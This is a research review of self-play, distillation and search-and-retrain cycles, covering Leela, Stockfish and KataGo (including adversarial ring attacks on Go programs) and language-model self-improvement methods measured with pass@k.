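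Contributors used this arrangement to replace the convolutional design that Leela had inherited from AlphaZero. In each layer of a convolutional network, a square receives information only from nearby squares, so information needs at least seven layers to cross the board. A transformer can connect distant squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* lists policy ratings without search, relative to T78, the strongest convolutional network. The first transformer, BT1, was rated 13 points above T78 in August 2022, and BT3, a network of about the same size as BT1, was 179 points above it by October 2023. BT4, finished in February 2024, was 270 points above T78 and used about 40% less computation per position.

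Doubling the size from BT3 to BT4 added 91 of the 270 points that BT4 gained over T78, so most of the improvement came before the doubling. Newer training games may also have helped. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on the same games and found that their adaptive encoding of the board added 83 Elo over a standard one, with about 9% more parameters. Their tests didn't measure how much of BT4's gain came from its design.

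A better network still helped when the engine searched for longer. Monroe and colleagues' network gave the full Leela engine a lead of 112 points at the shortest time limit and 105 points when both engines had four times as long. Leela with transformers has also won several Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) events, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

### Did BT4 fail when it returned to self-play?

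The February 2026 essay *Chess Engines Do Weird Stuff* argues that chess programs need self-play only once, to get close to the best achievable level, and that developers can then distill from the recorded games for years. As evidence, it reports that Leela's developers trained the BT4 network by distillation and that it got worse when they put it back into the self-play loop.

BT4 was trained by distillation. *Networks and Runs* lists BT4-spsa-1740, a tuned version of BT4, as a contributor's network trained on games from the official run test80. According to the Leela Chess Zero wiki, that run began in April 2022 with a convolutional network, so BT4 learned from the games of a network with a different design. Monroe and colleagues' 191-million-parameter network, which has the same dimensions as BT4, surpassed the network that had produced its training games.

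The claim that BT4 then got worse has much weaker support. The project's accounts of BT4 describe no such experiment. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* gives indirect evidence by listing BT3 above T82. T82 has the same width, depth and number of attention heads as BT3, and its name follows the project's convention for official self-play runs. But the project orders the list only roughly by strength and warns that some networks are too close to tell apart, so the listing suggests at most that a distilled network can match or beat a self-play network of the same shape.

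Even if BT4 did get worse, that would not mean that training on its search results could no longer improve it. A network can also lose strength if the randomness in the self-play games, the learning rate or the mixture of games is wrong. The transformer design itself was certainly used in self-play, since the April 2024 run that supplied Monroe and colleagues' training games already used a transformer with their encoding.

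Distilling from old games has a limit too, because the games stay the same while the student improves. In the forum thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, Schröder (2025) tested BT5, a possible successor to BT4. Kolby Mcgowan wrote there that BT5 had learned all it could from the test80 games and was better than BT4 only as a policy, playing worse at equal search. Another participant disagreed and expected BT5 to be stronger with long thinking times. Mcgowan also said that BT5's training had never finished and that its learning rate had dropped too early, so BT5 is not a clean test of whether more could be learned from the games.

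The essay argues that distillation works in chess because search is powerful there, and estimates that search is worth far more in chess than repeated sampling is for a language model. The chess estimate is plausible. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, search added 566 Elo points to an older Leela policy, about twice what the project's raw policy gained from T78 to BT4. The comparison with language models is harder to check because developers usually measure repeated sampling by the share of problems solved, which has no standard conversion to Elo.

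### Stockfish as a student of Leela

Leela's games have also helped train its main competitor, Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search and evaluates positions with a small neural network that runs on ordinary processors. In June 2021 Stockfish's developers adopted a network trained on Leela's data, as Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced. The Stockfish 14 release notes list this collaboration as one of two major steps forward in the program's evaluation. For Stockfish 19, the developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network, according to the Stockfish release notes.

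This is distillation from one system to another. Stockfish's developers want some of a large network's skill at evaluating positions in a network small enough to use at every step of a very fast search, whereas DeepMind's searchless chess network was meant to do without search. On the best hardware, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions per second, according to its notes for version 18, and Leela's network is far too slow for that. The distilled knowledge is valuable because the smaller network can combine it with more search than the larger one could perform.

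Stockfish kept improving, though apparently more slowly. Version 14 was at least 400 Elo ahead of a version from five years earlier, or about 80 points a year. Monroe and colleagues put the gain from version 16 to version 17 at about 46 points over 14 months, or roughly 39 a year. The tests may not be comparable, and at this level so many games end in draws that even a clearly better engine gains few points. Stockfish also adopted new search code, network designs and training methods along with the Leela data, so the effect of distillation can't be separated from theirs by comparing releases.

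### Errors that self-play does not visit

Elo describes strength with a single number, but Wu points out that skill has many dimensions. In kata1, KataGo networks play rating games only against each other, which KataGo's developers warn may inflate the ratings slightly. A weakness that all the networks share and none exploits will not show up in the ratings.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in the Go program KataGo. They trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Like KataGo, the adversary used a tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's own network instead of assuming that the opponent would play as it did. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

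The adversary's main attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, which KataGo continues to evaluate as safe until it is too late to prevent the capture. Human experts learned the method and beat strong Go programs with it. The attack also worked to some extent on other programs without further training against them, so the weakness was not limited to one KataGo training run.

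More search helped surprisingly little. KataGo still lost about 72% of its games to the adversary with 10 million visits per move, thousands of times the number in its ordinary rating games. A search normally corrects a policy by finding positions that the value estimate correctly scores as bad. Here the value estimate is wrong about the ring in nearly every line, so additional simulations repeat the error until the search reaches the capture. Even if such positions occasionally appeared in self-play, the search might not provide the right training target for the moves that led to them.

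Once developers know which positions self-play is missing, they can add them to the training cycle. An early example with KataGo involved Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a classical Go problem that modern programs consistently failed. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes another week of training on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of the self-play games starting from positions in the problem. KataGo's developers later responded similarly to the ring attack, by starting some self-play games from positions where it occurs.

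This protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against a new one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against three kinds of defended program. The adversaries won 91% of games against a KataGo network trained on the added positions, and 81% against one that had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The networks had learned to handle the examples in their training, but had not learned a rule that also covered the variations.

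The third defence changed the network design to a transformer, trained from scratch by self-play, but the adversaries still won 78% of games against it. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 may therefore make the program much stronger against ordinary opponents without removing this weakness.

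## Experiments that retrain language models on their own searched answers

Most experiments that repeat the cycle with language models use a set of problems with known answers. Researchers sample the model's attempts at each problem, retrain it on those a verifier accepts, and test it on other problems after each round.

Retraining language models on their own searched answers differs from expert iteration in Go in ways that affect how long the cycle can continue. A Go program creates new training positions whenever it plays, and its opponent improves along with it, whereas most language-model experiments use the same few thousand problems in every round. Language models also write out their reasoning during the test, so a higher score can come from longer reasoning as well as from a better policy.

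The best-known early version is STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. In its simplest form, the model attempts each problem once, and the researchers train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. The original method also showed the model the answers to problems it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to them. ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues published in 2023, samples many attempts per problem and trains on all the correct ones. Both methods retrain the original model in every round instead of training the latest one further, so progress carries over between rounds only through the examples the model generates.

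### Scores after each round

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and compared them with their own method, HSIR. They trained and tested the models on MedQA, which contains multiple-choice medical exam questions, and GSM8K, which contains school-level math word problems. They started each model with 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

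In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) concentrated on problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led to it, and kept the reasoning if the model could reach the answer from it. Then they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has a model attempt a problem several times and makes the successful attempts more likely. At the start of training, the model saw all the steps of its earlier reasoning. They then removed the steps one at a time, starting with the last, until the model had to solve the problem unaided.

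*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) trains a model to answer factual questions by looking up passages in Wikipedia. Each cycle begins with ordinary RLVR. The model then attempts each question five times, and the program picks the successful attempt with the fewest lookups. The researchers give a copy of the model the queries from that attempt and train the original to match the copy's predictions without them.

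The scores below are percentages. They come from different tests, so they are comparable only along a row.

| Method | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| EvoCoT | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| EvoCoT | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
| STaR | Qwen2.5, mean of three sizes | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
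| ReST-EM | Qwen2.5, mean of three sizes | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | Qwen2.5, mean of three sizes | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Search-E1 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 41.5 | 42.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Search-E1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.9 | 45.8 | 48.2 | – |

The EvoCoT models had already gone through ordinary RLVR before EvoCoT training began, and Search-E1's starting scores come from the end of its first RLVR stage.

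Some of the small changes are probably noise. R1-Qwen-1.5B's average score fell 0.9 points in the third round of EvoCoT, but a six-point drop on one of the six tests accounts for all of that, and its scores on the two tests closest to the training data rose. About half of its gain in the second round came from three more correct answers on a test with 40 problems. Llama 3.1 8B's decline seems less likely to be noise, since it lost 7 points on GSM8K, which has over 1,300 questions.

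Three rounds are too few to show where improvement stops. AlphaGo Zero's longer run had more than a thousand batches of self-play, though each was a much smaller step than a round of ReST-EM. Zhong and colleagues extended one comparison, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MedQA, to five rounds. The scores of STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while HSIR's kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

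The models in the table are also small, and the evidence on whether larger ones can keep improving for longer is mixed. The second cycle of Search-E1 added 2.4 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 to the smaller one. But three rounds of ReST-EM raised the smallest Qwen model by 7.4 points on MedQA and the largest by 2.8. In EvoCoT, a model's starting ability mattered more than its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Runs at the scale of major AI labs, with far more problems and computation, may behave differently.

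### What the starting examples contribute

Much of HSIR's apparent self-improvement depends on 1,000 solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which stay in the training data in every round. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter model by replacing them with solutions the model had written itself, with three of DeepSeek-R1's as a guide. The model started at 49.0% on MedQA with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 48.7% with its own. One round of HSIR raised these scores to 55.7% and 50.2%.

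With those examples, HSIR models averaged 71.3% on mathematics after three rounds, slightly above the 70.5% for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the whole training set. On MedQA, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% with HSIR and 74.0% with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A likely reason is that medical questions depend more on facts, and a model cannot learn a fact it lacks from its own answers. Song and colleagues found the same limit on trivia questions.

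### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

ReST-EM keeps every correct attempt, so a problem the model solves ten times out of ten supplies ten training examples, and a problem it solves once supplies one. The hard problems, from which the model could learn the most, therefore make up a small part of the data. Retraining then makes the model more reliable on the easy problems, and the imbalance can grow in the next round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the scores of STaR and ReST-EM eventually fall because the models overfit to easy examples.

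HSIR corrects the imbalance by reusing failed attempts. It looks for a point in the reasoning where the model gave the correct answer before switching to a wrong one. It cuts the text there, prompts the model for a final answer, and keeps the result if it is right. Of the MedQA questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one attempt in which the correct answer appeared before the model switched.

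After one round with the smallest model, ReST-EM scored 41.6% on MedQA, and adding the recovered attempts raised this to 44.5%. HSIR also removes repetitive reasoning from the training data. That step alone scored 42.7%, and the two together scored 45.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the recovered attempts, which rebalance the data towards hard questions. This is consistent with the five-round result, where HSIR kept improving after the other methods had begun to decline. HSIR still can't recover attempts on problems where the model never comes near the answer, so those problems remain out of reach.

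### Attempts that become too similar

A model can also stop improving because its attempts at a problem become nearly identical. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so if all the attempts succeed or all fail, that problem provides no training signal.

Liang and colleagues measured this effect during the second distillation stage of their 3-billion-parameter model. They saved the model at several points and started the next RLVR stage from each one.

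| Distillation steps | Different attempts out of five | Score at this point | Score after the next RLVR stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 3.8 | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 43.8 | 43.2 |

The version with the best immediate score was the worst starting point for further training. Distillation had made its attempts more uniform, so it had less to learn from them. Liang and colleagues therefore stop each distillation stage early, before the model's uncertainty about its next word falls below 85% of its initial level. The score after three cycles was 44.0% with this rule and 43.4% without it.

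Low diversity does not explain every plateau, though. As a control, the researchers ran RLVR without distillation for 700 steps, the same total as the full method. The score peaked at 42.7% and then fell to 42.2%, although the model had retained 93% of its initial uncertainty.

In the full method, sampling was still finding better answers when the gains from training became small. After the third RLVR stage, the model made both right and wrong attempts at 47% of the training questions it had just worked on. Search could still improve on a single attempt at these questions, but training gave the model little of that improvement. The researchers stopped after three cycles, when the gain from another stage had fallen below the variation between repeated runs, so they did not establish whether slow improvement would have continued.

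### Right answers with bad reasoning

The verifiers in these experiments check only the final answer, not the reasoning. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and ten random guesses include at least one right answer 94% of the time. A correct letter on MedQA is therefore weak evidence of sound medical reasoning, and training on attempts selected this way can teach the model bad arguments along with good ones. The recovered attempts in HSIR carry the same risk, because a model that switches between options may name the right one only in passing.

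The largest model that Zhong and colleagues used still failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions, or about 6%. Random guessing would leave slightly fewer unsolved. The model evidently repeats the same mistakes on these questions, so extra attempts help much less than their number suggests.

Liu and colleagues examined the problems that models still couldn't solve after EvoCoT training. One asks how many objects a juggler can juggle after five weeks if she starts with three and adds two each week. The answer is 13, but the model calculated 11. In one attempt it then rejected the correct answer, which the researchers had supplied. In another it kept the faulty calculation and added 13 at the end. The second attempt may pass the check, but it gives the model no usable method once the researchers start removing steps.

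They also found that the dataset's answer was wrong for more than 30 problems, about a tenth of those that remained unsolved. Training cannot make these problems useful, because the verifier rejects every correct solution.

Wrong labels sometimes do little harm in the short run. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the known answers with the majority vote of the model's own attempts, HSIR reached 68.6% after one round, compared with 69.2% with the true answers. One round is too few to show whether the errors would build up and cause a collapse, as they have in other work with majority votes.

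EvoCoT's results on its training problems suggest that different models stopped improving for different reasons. R1-Qwen-1.5B went from solving 68% of these problems to 90%, which left few hard problems for later rounds. Llama 3.1 8B still failed nearly half of them, but it could rarely write a valid solution even when shown the answer, so it had few good solutions to learn from. R1-Qwen-1.5B's 22-point gain on the training problems also brought a gain of only 3 points on the outside tests.

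### More computation on the same textbooks

If these methods are simply slow, running them for longer should help. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with physics. They gave several self-improvement methods the same 11 textbooks and evaluated them on olympiad problems and on difficult textbook exercises held out of the training material. For five of the methods, they also tracked the exercise scores as training continued.

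The base model was Qwen3-8B, which started at 29.4%. A question counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

| Method | What it changes | Total GPU-hours | Course of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonito | Model weights | 8 | Stays between 24% and 30% |
| ACE | Notes in the prompt | 63 | About 40% after 9 hours, then level |
| Intuitor | Model weights | 106 | About 42% at 75 hours, then 38% |
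| GEPA | Instructions in the prompt | 113 | 44% at 31 hours, then level |
| R-Zero | Model weights | 614 | About 42% at 495 hours, then 39% |

The amount of computation varied 76-fold across the methods, but every score levelled off or fell before the end. The best result came from GEPA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The declines of Intuitor and R-Zero may be noise, since R-Zero's final score varied by about 5 points between repeated evaluations. It is clearer that the methods stopped improving, because GEPA's score stayed level for more than 80 GPU-hours and three separate runs of ACE all stopped improving early.

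The three methods that change the weights all lack an outside verifier. Bonito extracts questions and answers from the textbooks and trains the model on them. Intuitor rewards the model for being confident, and R-Zero has the model invent problems and rewards answers that agree with one another. R-Zero can generate unlimited new problems but has no reliable way to check its solutions, and it did no better than methods with a fixed set of about 2,000 exercises. New problems seem to help only if something can check the answers.

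On the olympiad problems, the best method solved 7% completely. The unchanged model scored zero because Chen and colleagues had selected problems that it failed on all eight attempts, so it might have solved a few if it had tried again. They also tested five of the self-improved models with hints based on the textbooks, and four of them solved about 90% of the problems. The models could evidently carry out the solutions but had not learned which ideas to use.

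Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods are at fault, not the data or the amount of computation. The hints weaken that conclusion, because a much stronger model wrote them with access to the solutions. The hints specified which ideas to combine and in what order, which a student reading the textbooks would have to work out. When a different model wrote the hints, the unchanged Qwen3-8B solved 62% of the problems instead of 100%.

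A stronger base model did not clearly benefit either. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with three methods that do not change its weights. The model completely solved 59% of the textbook problems without these methods, 60% with one of them, and 51% and 52% with the other two. Each result comes from a single attempt per question.

### Giving the model harder problems each round

Some of the most encouraging results come from tasks where researchers can produce slightly harder problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, mazes and other tasks. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits usually fails on much longer ones, but it often gets slightly longer sums right. Lee and colleagues had the model answer these, added its answers to the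 training data, and moved on to longer sums. Over repeated rounds, the model's range grew from 10 digits to 100, with no apparent sign of levelling off.

The model's own answers served as labels, so a mistake in one round could spread to all later rounds. On some tasks, the researchers reduced this risk by discarding suspiciously short answers or keeping only answers that several models agreed on. The method works best when each step up in difficulty is small enough for most of the new answers to be right.

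Addition is an unusually favourable case because one short rule covers every length, so a model that has learned it needs no new ideas for longer sums. Mathematics competitions and medical exams have no comparable scale on which each problem closely resembles a slightly easier one. The experiment still shows that a cycle can run for many rounds when the supply of suitable problems grows as the model improves. The fixed problem sets in EvoCoT and HSIR do not allow this.

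SOAR, which Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer presented in 2025, creates new training examples from failed attempts. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A language model writes programs meant to turn each input grid into its output, then revises the most promising ones. Running a program on the example grids shows immediately whether it fits them.

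With search alone, the number of solved puzzles leveled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Retraining the model on the results of its search let the next search solve more puzzles at any given number of attempts. Each generation therefore improved the search as well as the policy, which expert iteration requires.

A program that fails its puzzle is still a correct solution to another puzzle, the one whose outputs it produces. SOAR relabels failed programs in this way and trains on them too, so the model can learn even from puzzles it has never solved. SOAR eventually solved 52% of the benchmark's public test puzzles. Relabelling works because a computer can run any program and record its outputs, and there is no obvious equivalent for a failed medical diagnosis or a faulty proof.

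### A teacher that improves along with its student

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in this group. Its method raised Qwen3-8B to 66.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, 35.6 points above an earlier method in which the teacher never changes. In both methods the teacher is a copy of the model that is also given the correct solution, which replaces search as the source of amplification.

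One round of the new method has four steps:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a response without seeing the solution.
2. The same model, now with the correct solution in view, goes through that response and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. It writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards the ones it gave when it could see the solution.
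4. The updated model takes both roles in the next round.

If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, training reduces

D = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

averaged over the response. The penalty is large where the teacher favours a token that the student considers unlikely, so the student can learn steps that it would rarely have tried. The direction of the comparison matters. When the researchers swapped q and p, the score fell to 60.4%.

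They also have the model try to shorten its responses, and train it on the rewrites that are shorter and still correct. Each round is a single update on a small batch of problems, and a run has at most 200 rounds, so these rounds are not comparable with those of STaR or EvoCoT.

Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which usually gives shorter responses. Yin and colleagues trained and tested the models in non-thinking mode.

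| Model | Untrained | Fixed teacher | Updated teacher | Untrained, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 30.4% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 22.9% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% | 36.9% |

The last column shows that the untrained 8-billion-parameter model already scored 62.1% in thinking mode, so most of the gain restored an ability it had before training. The trained model's 3.9-point lead over that score is about five of the 120 test problems. The smallest model, after training, scored 10 points below its own untrained score in thinking mode.

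Response lengths support this reading. Training increased the 8-billion-parameter model's average response from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, close to its 18,100 in thinking mode. When the researchers cut its responses off at about 8,000 tokens, it scored 28.5%, slightly below the 29.2% that the fixed-teacher model scored with responses half as long. The method had taught the model to use more computation per problem, whereas distillation in Go lets a network play well with less. But length alone was not enough. Forcing the fixed-teacher model to continue to 16,000 tokens raised its score only to 30.8%.

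Updating the teacher helps because the original model is not good at guiding corrections, even when it is shown the correct solution. When a response had reached a wrong answer, the original teacher still gave an average probability of 90% to ending it there, so a fixed teacher would have kept encouraging the model to stop. After 200 updates, the probability had fallen to 41%, and the teacher was much more likely to favour words such as "Wait" that begin a correction.

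Liang and colleagues found a related problem. When they gave the teacher a full successful attempt, including the answer, the final score was 42.0%, below the 42.6% they obtained without distillation. The student learned to look up less evidence, because a teacher that is given the answer doesn't need to search for it. Giving the teacher only the attempt's queries avoided this. In both cases, the extra information made the teacher more accurate but a less suitable example for a student that lacks it.

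The 35.6-point difference also overstates the effect of updating the teacher, because the earlier method differs in other ways, including where the solution appears in the prompt. When Yin and colleagues froze the teacher but kept the rest of their method the same, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% without the shorter rewrites and 41.0% with them. Updating the teacher therefore adds 18 to 25 points at that size and about 35 points in the 4-billion-parameter model.

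The gain on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is harder to explain as a return to longer reasoning. The model's score in non-thinking mode rose from 56.2% to 63.6%, while its average response stayed at about 8,500 tokens. Yin and colleagues do not report its score in thinking mode, so the gain may still reflect an ability the model already had.

This method also levelled off quickly. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked after 100 updates, and the 4-billion-parameter model stayed near 61% until the end of its run. Without the shorter rewrites, the smaller model peaked after 50 updates and then declined. The teacher had a solution to every problem, so a shortage of correct answers cannot explain why the gains stopped. The models may have recovered most of the ability that thinking mode already gave them, and further gains would have required new skills.

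## Tests of whether training adds ability or only makes it cheaper

If a language model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a verifier picks out any correct answer, then 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of solving the problem (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). If training then makes the model solve the problem every time, it needs one attempt instead of 50. That takes far less computation, but the model could already solve the problem by searching, so training has built the result of that search into the model without extending the range of problems it can solve.

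If training only made the model more reliable on problems its first version could solve with many attempts, the cycle would end once the model solved all of them reliably. To go further, training must also let the next search solve problems that earlier searches could not. Scores from each round can't separate these two effects if the model gets only one attempt per problem.

### Success within k attempts

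The usual test compares models on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it within k attempts. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

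where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 44%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

Pass@1 measures the model with a single attempt, and pass@k measures it with a search of k attempts and a perfect verifier, so the difference between them is a search gap. Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k. For example, an original model might solve each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model scores 60% at every k. The original scores 5% with one attempt, but it overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts and reaches almost 100%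 at 256.

Many researchers read such a crossing as a limit on self-improvement. The original model's search already solved every problem the trained model can solve, and the trained model's own search solves fewer. A next generation that started from the trained model would therefore have fewer solved problems to learn from. In Go, by contrast, a better policy usually made the next search stronger.

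### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by RLVR with their base models. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

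They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through one training run on 2,000 competition problems. The new problems are 821 other competition problems that the model did not train on. Scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
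| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the model's success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rose 18 points, or 31% of the original 59-point gap between pass@1 and its success rate with 256 attempts (pass@256). Most of this gain came in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps added only 3 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

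On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues tried six RLVR algorithms and found only small differences between them.

Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. So the network could learn to solve more problems, but the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 rather than its own attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that language differs from Go in a basic way. There are far too many possible texts to explore from scratch, so a language model mostly tries what its earlier training made likely, and RLVR can reward only what it tries. Training in chess showed a similar threshold and recovered none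 of the right moves that the policy had rated below 5%.

### ProRL and the invisible leash

In an early reply, Nvidia's ProRL researchers argued that RLVR had seemed limited because it had been tested mainly in areas where base models were already well trained, and that it could reach new solutions elsewhere. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and took several measures to keep its attempts varied. For example, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

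*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models and several others with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. For each trained model and its starting model, it counted the problems that only one of the two ever solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
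| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If both models solve a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, a test of 4,096 attempts each will show a gain 23% of the time and a loss 23% of the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL v2 lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

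After training, many problems took far fewer attempts to solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%.

ProRL's claims about areas outside mathematics were partly right. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and version 1 kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested. Long training can therefore help a model reach some new solutions, but these models lost access to more old solutions than they gained new ones.

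### Could the base models be guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly hit it in 8,192. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so the trained model makes fewer lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k is therefore misleading at very large k when there are few possible answers. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the example of 100 problems, at τ = 10%, the original model would score zero and the trained model would score 60%.

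Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figure was 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to check the reasoning and reports that flawed solutions do inflate ordinary pass@k, though such a judge also makes mistakes.

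Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead on numerical answers at thousands of attempts. It can't explain why base models also overtake trained ones in programming, where a solution must pass a whole set of tests. Cover@τ is too strict a measure for the cycle of search and training, because a verifier can find a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts, and training can use it if its reasoning is sound.

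### Why rare solutions disappear

A model's probabilities add up to one, so making one approach more likely makes others less likely. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) uses this to prove a theorem about a model that chooses among a fixed list of strategies. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

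Suppose strategy A solves 60 problems out of 100, strategy B solves the other 40, and the model uses each half the time. It then has a 50% chance of solving any given problem in one attempt. If training raises the use of A to 80%, pass@1 rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, but the success rate on B's problems falls from 50% to 20%. With only two attempts per problem, the original model solves 75% of the problems on average, and the trained model solves 72%.

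The loss can be avoided if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, or if the model can choose its strategy separately for each problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions, because under them the list of strategies never grows. Whether real training adds to the list is disputed.

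*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically samples eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. Further training on that problem can't extend what the model solves with 256 attempts, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of training problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two outside tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

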